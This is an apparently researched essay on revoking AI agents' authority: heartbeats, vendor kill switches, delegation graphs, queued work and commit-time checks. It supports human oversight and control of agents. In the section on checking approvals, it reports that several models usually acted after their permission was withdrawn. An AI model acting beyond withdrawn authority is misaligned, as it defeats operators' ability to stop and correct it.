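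A network fault can cut off agents that nobody has revoked. With the recommended settings, a child agent loses access if it receives no heartbeat from its parent for 40 seconds, and the service can't tell whether the cause was a fault or a revocation. Deochake accepts this as the right default for safety but calls it unacceptable for critical work. In a simulation, services wrongly refused 0.15 percent of attempts when 10 percent of heartbeats were lost at random, and 1.24 percent when 30 percent were lost. Real faults tend to come in bursts, with a broken connection losing every heartbeat at once, so these rates are weak evidence of how often services would wrongly refuse agents in practice.

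Operators can reduce these false alarms by sending heartbeats over two routes, allowing a grace period or handing out heartbeats in advance. A grace period lengthens the window. Handing out heartbeats in advance can also lengthen it, because the children may already hold valid heartbeats for the next few minutes when the operator stops the parent.

The scheme works only at services that adopt it. The purchasing agent's operator can install heartbeats, but the payment company has to add the checks. Partial adoption might make things worse. When combined with OAuth, Deochake's design gives tokens a long nominal life, for example 24 hours, because it relies on the heartbeats to end access. A service that made only the usual checks on such a token would accept it for the full 24 hours.

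The paper is a preprint by a single author who works for SentinelOne, a security software company. No one has verified its pen-and-paper proofs with the automated tools that cryptographers use for such protocols. The experiments ran on one desktop-class machine with simulated network conditions. They show that the mechanism behaves as its design implies, but not how it would behave across several companies and data centres.

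### What Okta's switch does

Okta's product for AI agents shows that the effect of revocation depends heavily on the tokens an agent already holds. In a March press release, Okta (2026) announced that the product could "instantly revoke all access tokens" if an agent strayed from its task. After releasing it, Okta advertised deactivating an agent as an "instant kill switch".

Okta's technical documentation describes a slower process. On its support site, Okta explains that the kill switch is manual and isn't triggered by policy violations or odd behaviour. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but its existing ones stay valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them. Okta also notes in its list of status types that the first step, deactivating the agent's record,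 doesn't affect the agent's credentials.

After the three steps alone, the agent can therefore keep using its token until it expires, which takes at most five minutes if the company has chosen Okta's minimum lifetime. Explicitly revoking the token ends access sooner only at services that check with the issuer.

The window also includes the time it takes to carry out the steps. Okta advises customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for the person on duty. The third step may also affect other programs that use the same issuing server, since they presumably can't get new tokens from it either.

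SC Media's *Okta enhances AI agent security with new platform features and Blueprint Alliance*, which summarises a report from Okta's conference, describes a planned switch that will revoke active tokens and end sessions when an administrator deactivates an agent. Okta has also launched a gateway that, according to SC Media's *Okta introduces AI agent runtime gateway for enhanced identity security*, sits in the path of the actions an agent attempts and enforces decisions as they happen. The gateway could refuse the agent's next call even if the token has not expired, provided the call goes through the gateway.

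Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how to stop an agent from receiving new tokens but includes no step for cancelling those it already has. For human users, Microsoft lists separate commands for disabling the account and revoking its refresh tokens. An administrator who has only disabled an agent should assume that its current access token works until it expires.

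## Withdrawing authority from sub-agents and shared agents

The purchasing agent's sub-agents may still hold working tokens after its own last token has expired. Suppose one of them, the delivery agent, tracks shipments and can reroute them to another address. If the finance manager withdraws the purchasing agent's approval and the delivery agent keeps rerouting lamps, the first half of premise 3 is false, because the withdrawal hasn't reached the sub-agents. Whether it reaches them depends on how they got their authority and whether anyone recorded it.

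### How one agent passes authority to another

The crudest way to delegate access is for the purchasing agent's program to copy its own access token to the delivery agent. Revoking that token stops both agents. But while the token is valid, the delivery agent can do everything the purchasing agent can, including placing orders, and the services can't tell which agent is calling.

*RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes a more careful OAuth method called token exchange. A program presents one token to the issuer and receives another, which can have narrower permissions, such as permission to reroute shipments but not to place orders. If the new token names only the user whose rights it carries, it doesn't show the service that an agent is involved. The token may also name the agent that is now acting and list any agents that acted before it, but the service must ignore those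 earlier agents when deciding whether to allow a request.

Token exchange doesn't ensure that revoking the purchasing agent's token also revokes the delivery agent's. Jones and colleagues write that the exchange does not tightly link the old and new tokens, and they leave it to each implementation whether to pass a revocation on. An issuer can therefore follow the standard, revoke the purchasing agent's token, and leave the delivery agent's token valid. It may also have given the delivery agent a refresh token, which the standard allows when a program needs access after the original credential is no longer valid.

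Some systems add what the standard leaves out. *xChk* (2026) describes an identity platform that records each agent's parent. When someone deletes an agent, the platform also revokes its descendants and their API keys. In *AgentCap* (2026), a proposed authorisation system, each agent signs the permission it passes on. For each request, the system checks the links from the caller's token back to the root and refuses the request unless all of them are valid at that moment. Nobody has to find the sub-agents, because their tokens fail once the system registers that a link above them is no longer valid. Heartbeat systems also cut off sub-agents, by letting their credentials lapse.

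### When a chain becomes a graph

Suppose the company also runs a returns agent, which uses the same delivery agent to send back faulty goods. The delivery agent now has two parents, so the agents no longer form a tree.

In a delegation graph, each agent is a point, and each delegation is an arrow from the agent that gives authority to the agent that receives it. A root is a party whose authority comes from nobody else in the graph, which here means the company. An agent has authority if a path of valid delegations leads to it from a root.

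Many designs record delegation only as chains. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), a design for federal government systems, each delegation token contains the digital fingerprint of one parent token. This design can still work for a shared agent if the agent holds a separate token from each parent and uses the right one for each job. Revoking the purchasing agent's delegation then disables only the token that came from that agent. Problems arise when a system has to turn a withdrawn delegation into a list of agents to switch off.

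People can revoke a credential, a delegation or a whole agent, with different results for the delivery agent:

| What someone revokes | What the delivery agent loses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| One of its tokens | The use of that token | Both delegations, so it may be able to get a new token |
| The purchasing agent's delegation to it | Any authority that came only through the purchasing agent | Its authority from the returns agent |
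| The delivery agent itself | All its authority, whoever granted it | Its own sub-agents may still hold working tokens |

### What should stop when one delegation ends

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for withdrawing a single delegation. An agent should stop if a path from a root led to it before the withdrawal and none does afterwards. For a delegation *e* in a graph *G*, the set of agents to stop is:

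T(e, G) = reach(G) − reach(G − e)

Here reach(G) is the set of agents reachable from a root, and G − e is the graph G without the withdrawn delegation *e*. An agent is in reach(G) but not in reach(G − e) only if every path to it from a root used *e*. Their program finds these agents by tracing the graph twice, which takes about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents.

The rule also gives a way to count mistakes. Over-revocation is the number of agents outside the set that a system stops, interrupting legitimate work. Under-revocation is the number of agents inside the set that it fails to stop, leaving them active when they should have lost their authority.

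#### The shared delivery agent

Call the purchasing agent A, the returns agent B and the delivery agent C. C has a sub-agent, D, that reads the carriers' tracking pages. The delegations are:

- company → A → C → D
- company → B → C

The finance manager withdraws the delegation from A to C. Paths from the company lead to A, B, C and D before the withdrawal, and they still lead to all four afterwards because C and D remain connected through B. No agent loses its path, so none should stop.

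A system that cascades revocation down the tree gets this wrong. It stops C and everything below it, including D. That is two agents too many, and the returns agent's parcels stop moving. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026), a survey, recommends that revocation cascade along the delegation chain, which is good advice as long as the delegations form a chain.

#### The delegate in another company

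This time there is no returns agent, and D belongs to the carrier, a separate company with its own issuer. The only path is company → A → C → D.

When the finance manager withdraws the delegation from A to C, the company's authority reaches only A, so C and D should both stop. But a cascade confined to the company's own systems stops C and not D. D, the carrier's agent, keeps working on authority that has ended, so the under-revocation is one. Liu and colleagues point out that this confinement is normal. For example, OAuth revocation takes place at the issuer that granted the token.

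#### What VERA adds to an old rule

Databases have long had something similar. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the *REVOKE* command withdraws privileges. According to its manual page, the cascade affects only privileges traceable to the user who lost theirs, and a user may keep a privilege that someone else also granted.

A database holds all its grants in one place, but companies don't share a database. VERA replaces the central record with signatures. The delegating company signs each delegation, and the receiving company signs a list of all the delegations its agent has accepted. Only the delegating company can sign a revocation. It can then send the carrier a list of agents to stop and a surviving delegation path for each agent that continues. The carrier can check this evidence without asking a central authority or seeing the whole graph. The evidence was only modestly smaller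 than the full signed graph, at 65 to 69 percent of its size.

#### Two withdrawals together

In the example of the shared delivery agent, the finance manager could withdraw A's delegation to C at the same moment that the operations manager withdraws B's. Neither withdrawal cuts C off by itself, so the set of agents to stop is empty for each. A program that works out the two sets separately and then combines them won't stop any agents. But C and D should both stop, because no path leads to either of them once both delegations are gone.

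The correct calculation removes all the withdrawn delegations, R, before looking for paths:

T(R, G) = reach(G) − reach(G − R)

A program can also avoid the mistake by handling the withdrawals one at a time and updating the graph after each. Liu and colleagues tried the faulty method on 39,991 groups of two to four delegations in randomly generated graphs, and it missed at least one agent in about 21 percent of cases. The graphs were artificial, so the percentage is a poor guide to real systems, but people are likely to revoke many delegations at once in an emergency, such as after someone steals a key.

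### The test on LangGraph

Liu and colleagues tested VERA on workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for coordinating multiple agents. They used 25 combinations of workflow and input, which they call cells. Seven were fixed workflows and 18 were variations on customer support. They ran each cell 20 times and converted the logs into 2,000 signed delegations. Thirteen cells had an agent with more than one parent, and eight had agents shared across companies.

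They then picked 320 withdrawals in which the agent losing a delegation had another parent. In all 320, VERA's rule kept the shared agent working, whereas a tree cascade stopped it.

The result is less impressive than it sounds because the repeated runs were deterministic, so the 320 cases probably amount to 16 different ones. It also follows almost directly from the definitions, since the rule keeps any agent that has another path, and the cases were chosen because they had one. The test does show that the software can recover a usable graph from a real framework's logs and apply the rule to it correctly. The software also rejected all 500 revocations signed by the wrong party.

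A broader comparison of 1,960 withdrawals used VERA's rule as the standard of correctness. The tree cascade stopped exactly the right agents in 35.7 percent of cases, and the cascade confined to one company did so in 49.0 percent. The confined cascade stopped too few agents in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have stopped an agent in another company. Rechecking every agent against the complete graph was as accurate as VERA, but only a service that holds the complete graph can do that.

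None of this shows how common shared agents are in deployment, since Liu and colleagues chose the workflows themselves. They also extracted 47 graphs from the code of 28 open-source LangGraph applications written by other people, and 31 of those graphs had a point with more than one parent. This suggests that sharing is not unusual. But an arrow in such a graph means only that one step can lead to another, and the steps may all run under a single grant of authority. Also, 29 of the graphs contained loops, which VERA can't handle until someone unrolls them into separate rounds.

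The test also doesn't check whether revocation notices arrive, and Liu and colleagues leave their delivery to other systems. They suggest planning for the number of calls an agent can make during a token's lifetime plus the time a notice takes to arrive. With a five-minute token and a notice that takes one minute to arrive, an agent making one call every two seconds could make 180 calls.

### When a surviving path is not enough

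VERA's rule suits cases where the aim is to end only one agent's use of another. If the finance manager doesn't want the purchasing agent to use the delivery agent any more, there is no reason for the returns agent to lose access to it too.

This rule is wrong if someone has hijacked the delivery agent. The returns agent's delegation is still valid, so withdrawing only the purchasing agent's would leave the hijacked agent running. The company has to withdraw every delegation path to the delivery agent. In VERA's terms, R must then contain both A's delegation to C and B's delegation to C. An operator in a hurry can easily withdraw only the purchasing agent's delegation, because the strange behaviour may have first appeared in that agent.

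Researchers on access control made the same distinction for human employees. Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum (2019), in *Technical report of "The Knowledge Base Paradigm Applied to Delegation Revocation"*, compare an employee who moves to another job with one who has abused his rights. In the case of the move, it makes sense to keep the permissions he gave to others. In the case of abuse, it makes sense to delete them. They formalise eight ways of revoking, from a classification by Hagström and colleagues, which differ in three respects:

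- The revocation affects only the direct recipient (local) or everyone further down as well (global).
- It leaves permissions from other grantors in place (weak) or overrides them (strong).
- It deletes the permission or merely blocks it.

VERA's rule is essentially a weak global deletion. If an agent has been hijacked, a strong global deletion is needed. If the company is only replacing the purchasing agent with a newer version, a weak local deletion would fit better, in which the old agent loses its authority and the company reissues the sub-agents' permissions directly so that they can keep working.

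A strong revocation can override other grantors only if their authority depends on the revoker. The company can cut the path through its own returns agent. But if the delivery agent belongs to the carrier and also works for another customer, the company has no power over that customer's delegation and, under VERA, couldn't sign a valid revocation of it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes this as a loss of "unilateral reach", which happens once organisations deploy agents into a shared environment. The company can still withdraw its own delegation and tell its own services to refuse the carrier's agent, but it has to ask others to do anything further.

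Cutting every delegation path may not last either. The returns agent's program might delegate to the delivery agent again a minute later, since nobody has instructed it not to. A standing block would prevent this only in a system where blocks override permissions. Hagström and colleagues left open which should take precedence. In *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP*, Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues (2014) give precedence to permissions and treat a block as a temporary measure that people can undo.

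#### Agents that need several approvals

A surviving path can also be insufficient when an agent needs more than one approval. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes several types of delegation for agents, including a group delegation that is valid only if several parties authorise it, such as two out of three. Suppose the delivery agent may reroute a shipment worth over $5,000 only if both the purchasing agent and the returns agent approve. If the purchasing agent's approval is withdrawn, the path through the returns agent remains, but the delivery agent may no longer reroute the shipment. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such policies need a different calculation.

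In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose that the system record, for each piece of work, every combination of grants that would be just enough to authorise it. If either parent can authorise the rerouting alone, there are two combinations of one grant each, and if both must approve, there is one combination of two grants. After a withdrawal, the work can continue only under a combination that doesn't include the withdrawn grant.

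Zhu and Wang also find a gap in the simpler case, where authority from either parent is enough. Suppose the finance manager withdraws the purchasing agent's delegation while the delivery agent is halfway through rerouting the lamps for it. The delivery agent rightly keeps its authority from the returns agent. But if it finishes rerouting the lamps, it has laundered the withdrawn authority, because it is still doing the purchasing agent's work. Zhu and Wang would let the job continue only if the system makes a new decision that the returns agent's grant covers it, and records the switch. A grant for handling returns probably doesn't cover new lamps, so this job should stop. Jobs that the delivery agent has already placed in another company's queue may go ahead regardless.

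### Delegations nobody recorded

All of these calculations need an accurate graph. If the purchasing agent gives a new sub-agent a copy of its token and nobody records it, a cascade won't reach the sub-agent. If the returns agent's delegation to the delivery agent is missing from the graph, the system will find no surviving path to the delivery agent and will stop it when it should have continued.

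VERA handles the missing path fairly well. The receiving company signs a list of the delegations its agent accepted, so the carrier can notice if the evidence omits one. The software caught all 260 such omissions in the LangGraph test. This protection relies on companies signing truthful lists. A delegation counts in VERA only after both sides have signed it, so the unrecorded sub-agent would have no authority at a service that required this evidence. However, most services check only the token, so they would accept a copied one.

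Records go missing even when no one is trying to hide anything. Surapani and colleagues describe a coordinating agent that gives a sub-agent only part of the task, after which the sub-agent calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs in but not the user. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual's proposal for a standard, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing OAuth specifications have no consistent way to represent agents acting for someone else across different kinds of token. In *xChk*, the cascade follows the platform's own list of parents, but whoever integrates the platform supplies the delegation chain attached to a credential, so the two could disagree. Before version 16, PostgreSQL didn't track dependent grants of role membership, so a cascade had no effect on them.

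South describes two token formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, that let an agent derive a weaker token for a sub-agent without contacting the issuer. This avoids the delay of a central exchange but can leave the issuer with no list of the sub-agents. A service can still refuse the sub-agents if it checks the original token from which their tokens derive.

*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows that an up-to-date list of who is allowed to do what isn't enough to determine who should lose permission when authority is revoked. In its example, a company authorises a manager agent, which authorises a second agent to export data. In one version, the company has also authorised the second agent directly. The list is the same in both versions, since both agents may export. If the company then revokes the manager's authority, the second agent should keep its permission only if the company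 also authorised it directly, which can't be determined from the list.

The number of such hidden differences grows quickly with the number of agents. With ten agents below the root, Choi and colleagues' formula gives at least 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, sets of grants that let exactly the same agents reach one another today but require different decisions after some future revocation. Telling these sets apart takes only 45 bits of storage, so keeping the record is much easier than reconstructing it afterwards.

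An agent's own language model is poorly suited to tracking which grants of authority still hold. Choi and colleagues gave four open-weight language models 16 pairs of cases that looked alike but needed opposite answers. With only a short extract of the history, the models got at most 2 of the 16 pairs right. When a trusted system supplied the correct decision along with the extract, they got 15 or 16. The low scores partly reflect missing information, since a short extract can leave out the one grant that matters. However, in a separate test, models also answered wrongly from saved records that a rule-based program had used to decide four fixed test cases correctly. These tests are small, but ordinary software can track grants exactly, so there seems little reason to leave the job to a language model.

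An operator can also make unrecorded delegation harder by not giving agents reusable credentials. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes designs in which an intermediary holds the credentials and carries out each permitted operation for the agent. The purchasing agent then has no token to copy. It can still submit a sub-agent's requests as its own, but those requests fail once the intermediary stops serving the purchasing agent.

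## Queued work, cached permissions and the test for complete revocation

Suppose that at 10:00 the purchasing agent reserves four hundred lamps with the supplier and leaves a message in the supplier's queue to confirm the reservation at noon. At 10:20 the finance manager decides to stop the agent. The supplier's system acknowledges a request to cancel the agent's task, the issuer revokes the token, and the operator ends the agent's program. At noon a program at the supplier takes the message off the queue and turns the reservation into an order. It doesn't need the agent's token, because the supplier already checked the token at 10:00.

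Zhu and Wang build their protocol for stopping long-running agents around a case like this one. The operator has three true reports, but each covers less than the operator needs to know. The acknowledgement means only that a service has agreed to try to cancel. Both the Model Context Protocol and A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, treat cancellation as a request that may arrive too late to carry out. The revocation invalidates only one token, and the end of the program doesn't show what happened to jobs it left elsewhere.

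Premise 3 requires the withdrawal to reach work in progress as well as delegates. To confirm that it has, an operator needs evidence from the places where that work can still take effect.

### Retiring an authority rather than a token

Zhu and Wang's protocol retires the approval itself, along with everything that depends on it. Each approval has a generation number, which every job and message under it carries. If the finance manager's approval is in its seventh generation, the protocol works like this:

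1. The issuer retires generation 7 and moves its counter to 8. From then on it refuses to create, extend or pass on any permission under generation 7. In the same step it fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages that agents have already sent under the old approval.
2. Every service that can still act under the old approval sets up a barrier, a rule that refuses any action under generation 7. The service checks the rule at the last moment before it commits to the action. When the noon message comes off the queue, the supplier's order system finds a 7 where it now requires at least an 8, and refuses.
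3. A coordinating program accounts for the messages between services. Every message has its own identifier, and each one on the list must have exactly one recorded end. Either a service on the list accepted it as a job, or a barrier refused it, or it expired.
4. A verifying program combines the signed reports from all the services and returns one of three verdicts: stopped, not stopped, or cannot tell.

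The third step deals with messages in transit. The carrier's system might report that it has nothing left to send just before it sends the supplier a message, and the supplier's system might report that nothing has arrived just before that message does. Both reports would be true when made, but the company would wrongly conclude that no work was left. The protocol matches individual identifiers rather than totals because one lost message and one duplicate would leave the totals equal.

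The verdict is "not stopped" if any job or message is proven to be still live, even when other evidence is missing. It is "cannot tell" if no job or message is known to be live but a report is missing, is out of date or conflicts with another. A timeout never changes either verdict to "stopped". Work under a different approval may continue, so the delivery agent can keep sending back faulty goods for the returns agent.

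A verdict of "stopped" can be correct even when four hundred lamps are on their way. The order may have gone through after the issuer retired the approval but before the supplier's barrier was in place, in which case the supplier has to produce a receipt showing that it accepted the order before the barrier. The verdict means that no further action can happen under the old approval, and that the company knows about every earlier action still open at the cut.

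### The test suite

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 cases. The most informative ones compare three ways of stopping the same job. In each, a worker program confirmed that it had scheduled an action before the controlling program intervened. The worker acknowledged the cancellation and attempted the action anyway.

| What the controller did | Late actions that went through |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 of 2 |
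| Cancelled it and retired the approval at the issuer | 1 of 1 |
| Did both and set up a barrier at the service | 0 of 2 |

The barrier stopped the scheduled job. Retiring the approval had no effect on the job, because it only prevents new grants. The barrier also held when the system restarted with the barrier already in place, and when a program tried to act on information it had loaded before the approval ended.

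All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified in advance. A separately written checking program reached the same result in every case and rejected all 44 records that they had altered to hide a fault. This is good evidence that the software follows its design, but not that it would work with real services, because the tests ran on a local file, with harmless records in place of orders and payments. Zhu and Wang are both affiliated with Accentrust, in Canada, as well as with a university.

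### Services that reveal nothing

The protocol can't return "stopped" if one of the services is opaque, meaning that it neither lists all its outstanding jobs nor offers a barrier. Zhu and Wang prove this by comparing a case where the supplier has no work left from the purchasing agent with one where it has a single delayed job that will place an order tomorrow. If the supplier reveals the same information in both cases, any verifying program must give the same verdict in both. "Stopped" would be wrong in the second case, so the only safe answer is "cannot tell", even though the work has stopped in the first.

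I think this is the most important practical limit on the protocol. An ordinary supplier has no reason to keep generation numbers for its customers' approvals, so a company that adopted the protocol today would probably get "cannot tell" for most of its outside services. That answer could be permanent, because a service that never reconnects can't send its report. The proof also assumes that the list of services is complete, so the verdict doesn't cover a second supplier that the agent found but nobody listed.

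"Cannot tell" is still useful to an operator. It identifies the supplier whose sales desk somebody should telephone before noon.

### Work already past the check

The gap also appears in Kafka, a widely used system that stores streams of messages and passes them between programs. Kafka usually runs on several servers, called brokers, each of which checks permissions. In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) paused a write request just after a broker had approved it, deleted the permission, and waited until every broker had applied the deletion. When he let the request continue, Kafka still wrote the message.

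Santos-Grueiro's first model of the system had missed this. It counted revocation as complete once every broker had applied the change. All the brokers had applied it, but the model left out the later step in which Kafka writes the message. He calls the last point at which anyone can still prevent an effect the "effect frontier", and argues that a proof of revocation is worth little if it ends before that point.

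NATS, another messaging system, has a command that purges stored messages. After a purge, NATS can show no stored or pending messages while a program that received one earlier is still working on it and can still publish the result. An administrator therefore can't conclude from an empty queue that all work has stopped.

These cases distinguish two claims that people easily confuse. The first is that nobody can obtain new permission under the old grant. The second is that no permission already given can still lead to an unwanted effect. In Kafka, the first was true but the second was false. Neither claim requires all work to stop, so a job can run to the end if it can only do what its owner still accepts.

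For Kafka, Santos-Grueiro built a gate that blocks new use of the revoked permission and reports the revocation complete only after earlier requests have finished. The operator waits a little longer for an accurate report. The gate worked for the one kind of write he studied, on a fixed set of brokers, without delaying unrelated requests. He chose his cases in Kafka, NATS and two other systems for their variety, so they don't indicate how often the problem occurs.

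### Permissions that gateways remember

Gateways cause a similar problem even when no work is queued. A gateway may keep a copy of an agent's permission, much as a service may reuse the issuer's replies. After a revocation, someone has to notify every gateway that holds a copy.

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides revocation into six stages. The issuer sends a signed notice to a receiver, a program that passes it on to a group of gateways.

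| Stage | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | Nobody else has heard of it |
| C1 | The notice is in the issuer's outgoing queue | It may never leave |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice | It may lose the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the notice | The gateways may still allow calls |
| C4 | Every gateway has stored an instruction to refuse and returned a receipt | Calls may have slipped through before that |
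| C5 | No protected action has gone through any gateway during a set period | Actions may follow later, or through a gateway nobody listed |

For a delegation *e* and an observation period *W*, the test for completion is:

Complete(e, W) = C0(e) and, for every gateway g, C4(g, e) and C5(g, e, W)

C1 to C3 aren't in the formula because they show progress but aren't required. A notice that reached every gateway by another route would work just as well. The evidence for C5 has to come from the place where the action would take effect, such as the supplier's order book, because a faulty gateway's log may be wrong.

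Two of the three authors also wrote the paper on VERA.

#### Why a stored notice proves nothing

Liu and colleagues prove that no test can establish completion if its evidence ends at C3. As in the argument about opaque services, they compare two cases with identical records. In both, the receiver has stored the issuer's notice. In the first case, the receiver passes the notice on and every gateway refuses the agent. In the second, the receiver has lost its connection to one gateway, which lets an order through. A test limited to the issuer's and receiver's records up to C3 gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

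The proof allows for exceptions under stronger assumptions. If gateways refuse every call after a minute without contact from the receiver, a stored notice and a minute's wait could be enough. But a broken connection then stops every agent, as it does with heartbeats.

#### The sixteen-host experiment

Liu and colleagues then deliberately broke the connection. They rented sixteen cloud servers, eight of which ran gateways. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent revocation notices to two receivers, A and B, with four gateways each. After each revocation, a test program made 225 calls, and every call that got through wrote a file or a database row.

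With everything working, the gateways refused all 225 calls. Then a network rule on receiver B blocked only its messages to its four gateways. Both receivers acknowledged the notice and stored it, so Keycloak's records showed a successful delivery, but 112 of the 225 calls took effect. Once the researchers removed the rule, B's gateways received the notice and no calls took effect.

The figure of 49.78 percent is the share of calls that the researchers had assigned to B's gateways before the experiment began, not a failure rate. Those 112 calls were the ones that went through. If B had controlled two gateways instead of four, the figure would have been about 25 percent. The researchers ran the sequence thirty times on each of two sets of servers and got the same count every time. This shows that the result is reliable under these conditions, but not how often such a connection breaks in practice.

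Keycloak was not at fault. It treated the notice as delivered once B had acknowledged it, so it no longer held the notice for collection. Liu and colleagues suggest keeping a notice open until the gateways' receipts arrive, which would give the issuer a reason to resend it.

#### The live agent

The calls in that experiment came from a fixed list. For a more realistic test, Liu and colleagues used an agent from MCPMark, a public set of tasks for agents that work with files and databases. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and chose each call after seeing the result of the previous one. The researchers gave it ten tasks, twice each, under each condition, and revoked its authority just after its first tool call.

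When the notice reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more calls. The gateways refused all of them, and nothing changed in the files or databases. When the receivers stored the notice but the gateways didn't get it, the agent made 344 more calls, which all went through and caused 145 changes.

An agent that meets refusals tends to give up sooner, so the difference between 344 and 31 does not measure how much revocation reduces an agent's efforts. The figures for the changes are more informative, although they also depend on the tasks. In four of the twenty runs without enforcement, the agent changed nothing after the revocation. The agent was also not very capable, and completed its task correctly in only 4 of 60 runs across all conditions.

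#### Where the six-stage test falls short

Liu and colleagues turned the stages into a monitoring program that returns "complete", "partial", "indeterminate" or "violated". Once the monitor has recorded an action that should not have happened, a later receipt doesn't clear the verdict. They compared the monitor with simpler rules on eight constructed cases, in only one of which revocation was complete. A rule that treated a stored notice as completion was wrong in seven cases. A rule that relied on the gateways' receipts was wrong in five, sometimes because actions had already gone through. The monitor made no mistakes, but Liu and colleagues had built it to pass these cases, and they also wrote the receivers and gateways.

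A verdict of "complete" covers only the gateways, calls and period that the operator listed beforehand. If the finance manager revokes at 10:20 and the observation period lasts an hour, the monitor can return "complete" at 11:20 even though the supplier will still confirm the reservation at noon. Observation therefore can't replace a search for scheduled work. Zhu and Wang's protocol would find the noon order if the supplier took part. An operator who relies on the six stages should at least set an observation period that outlasts every job known to be waiting.

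### Checking the approval at the last moment

Both methods try to establish that no queued work or cached permissions remain. A service can also make any that do remain harmless by checking the approval again just before it makes a change permanent. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls this commit-time authorization. Under this rule, the supplier's system would check for a valid approval at noon, find that the finance manager had withdrawn it at 10:20, and drop the order.

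The check and the change have to happen as one indivisible step, or the approval could end between them. This is easy if the same service stores the approvals and the orders. If the approvals are in the company's system and the orders are in the supplier's, the company's system can issue a reservation that is valid for one exact order, works once and soon expires. A withdrawal may come too late to stop an order whose reservation has already been issued, but the risk is limited to that order and ends when the reservation does.

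The service also has to check that a single approval satisfies every condition, as Santos-Grueiro requires. Suppose the finance manager approves an order at $45 a lamp. The price rises to $60, she approves the order again, and then she withdraws the second approval. Nobody has formally cancelled the first. A service that checks each condition separately finds a live approval (the first) and a current price (from the second) and lets the order through, although she has withdrawn her only approval at $60.

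He found 17 security flaws of this general kind that the makers of three agent products had published and fixed. In 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other 5, the approval survived a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script. He also reports that LangChain and OpenHands, two common toolkits for building agents, carry out approved calls without reading the approval again.

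In one test, Santos-Grueiro had coding agents on OpenHands fix bugs and publish the result, but withdrew their permission to publish to the live system before they reached that step. A publishing service that checked only whether the files had changed accepted all 12 unauthorised releases, while one that checked the approval immediately before release accepted none. After 11 of the 12 refusals, the agents preserved their work by publishing it to a test system, which their instructions allowed.

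Telling the agent about the withdrawal was less reliable. In a study with five models, a timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer of those by Qwen and Gemma. Without a notice, all five usually acted anyway, even when they could have looked up the change.

The extra check took less than a millisecond on average, so the delay is a minor obstacle. Adoption is a bigger one, because the service that makes the change has to build the check. The check does not cover actions that reach their target by another route.

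### What nobody can take back

By 12:01 the supplier may have accepted the order. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that what revocation can still prevent depends on how far the work has got. Revocation blocks requests the agent hasn't sent yet, but once a request has been sent, only the service that received it can stop it.

Revocation is harder to handle when the outcome of an earlier request is unknown. Suppose the purchasing agent submits an order for forty lamps, but the connection times out before it gets a reply. The finance manager then revokes its token. The agent can't try again, but the first order may already have gone through. If the office manager now orders forty lamps himself, the company may receive eighty. The survey recommends asking the service about the original request and treating the money as possibly spent until there is an answer.

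Online services often guard against accidental repeats by giving each request an identifier and ignoring a second request with the same one. This works for ordinary software, which repeats the request unchanged. But an agent may react to a timeout by making a new plan, such as replacing an order of forty with two orders of twenty, and the service will not recognise those as repeats.

The company can return lamps for a refund, but if the agent has emailed the customer list to an outsider, the company can't get it back. Santos-Grueiro separates compensation from revocation and says that a refund doesn't change the fact that an unauthorised payment took place. Zhu and Wang also separate the two, and treat undoing an effect as a new job that needs its own authority.

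The finance manager might cancel the lamp order fastest through the purchasing agent, but the agent's credentials no longer work, so a person has to find the order and cancel it. If the agent has only made a mistake, it may be better to narrow its access first so that it can cancel orders but not place them, though this is too risky if someone has hijacked it.

Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, an opinion article that promotes a compliance product, suggests sorting an agent's unfinished work by whether anyone can undo it. That seems the right order for the telephone calls in an emergency. The article also suggests comparing, afterwards, the time someone disabled the agent's identity with the time of the last action under that identity. If the action came later, the agent is still working. This check takes almost no effort, but it would miss the noon order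 if the supplier's log records the order under the name of the supplier's own program.

### Jobs that start when an agent falls silent

Stopping an agent can also trigger new work. Suppose someone at the company wrote a backup script last year in case the purchasing agent crashed. The agent sends the script a signal every hour, and if a signal doesn't arrive, the script places all outstanding orders itself. The finance manager stops the agent at 10:20, the 11:00 signal doesn't arrive, and the script orders four hundred lamps.

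In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes this danger and concludes that people must disable such a job before they stop the agent. Lu writes about testing AI systems before release, but the reasoning applies equally to agents in use. The article proposes designs and doesn't report trials of them.

Under Lu's design, the system around the agent keeps a record of every job the agent starts, delegates or schedules, and the agent can't alter that record. To shut the agent down, a controlling program looks up the related work, cancels whatever is running or waiting, switches off the schedules and revokes access. If the agent provides an essential service to the company, a trusted replacement takes over before the agent stops. An independent program then checks for running processes, pending tasks and access that still works.

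The order of these steps matters because revocation alone can trigger the script. If the agent needs its token to send the hourly signal, revoking the token stops the signal even though the agent's program is still running. Deochake's heartbeats carry the same risk, because a backup job set to run when the parent agent's heartbeats stop would start just as the sub-agents stop.

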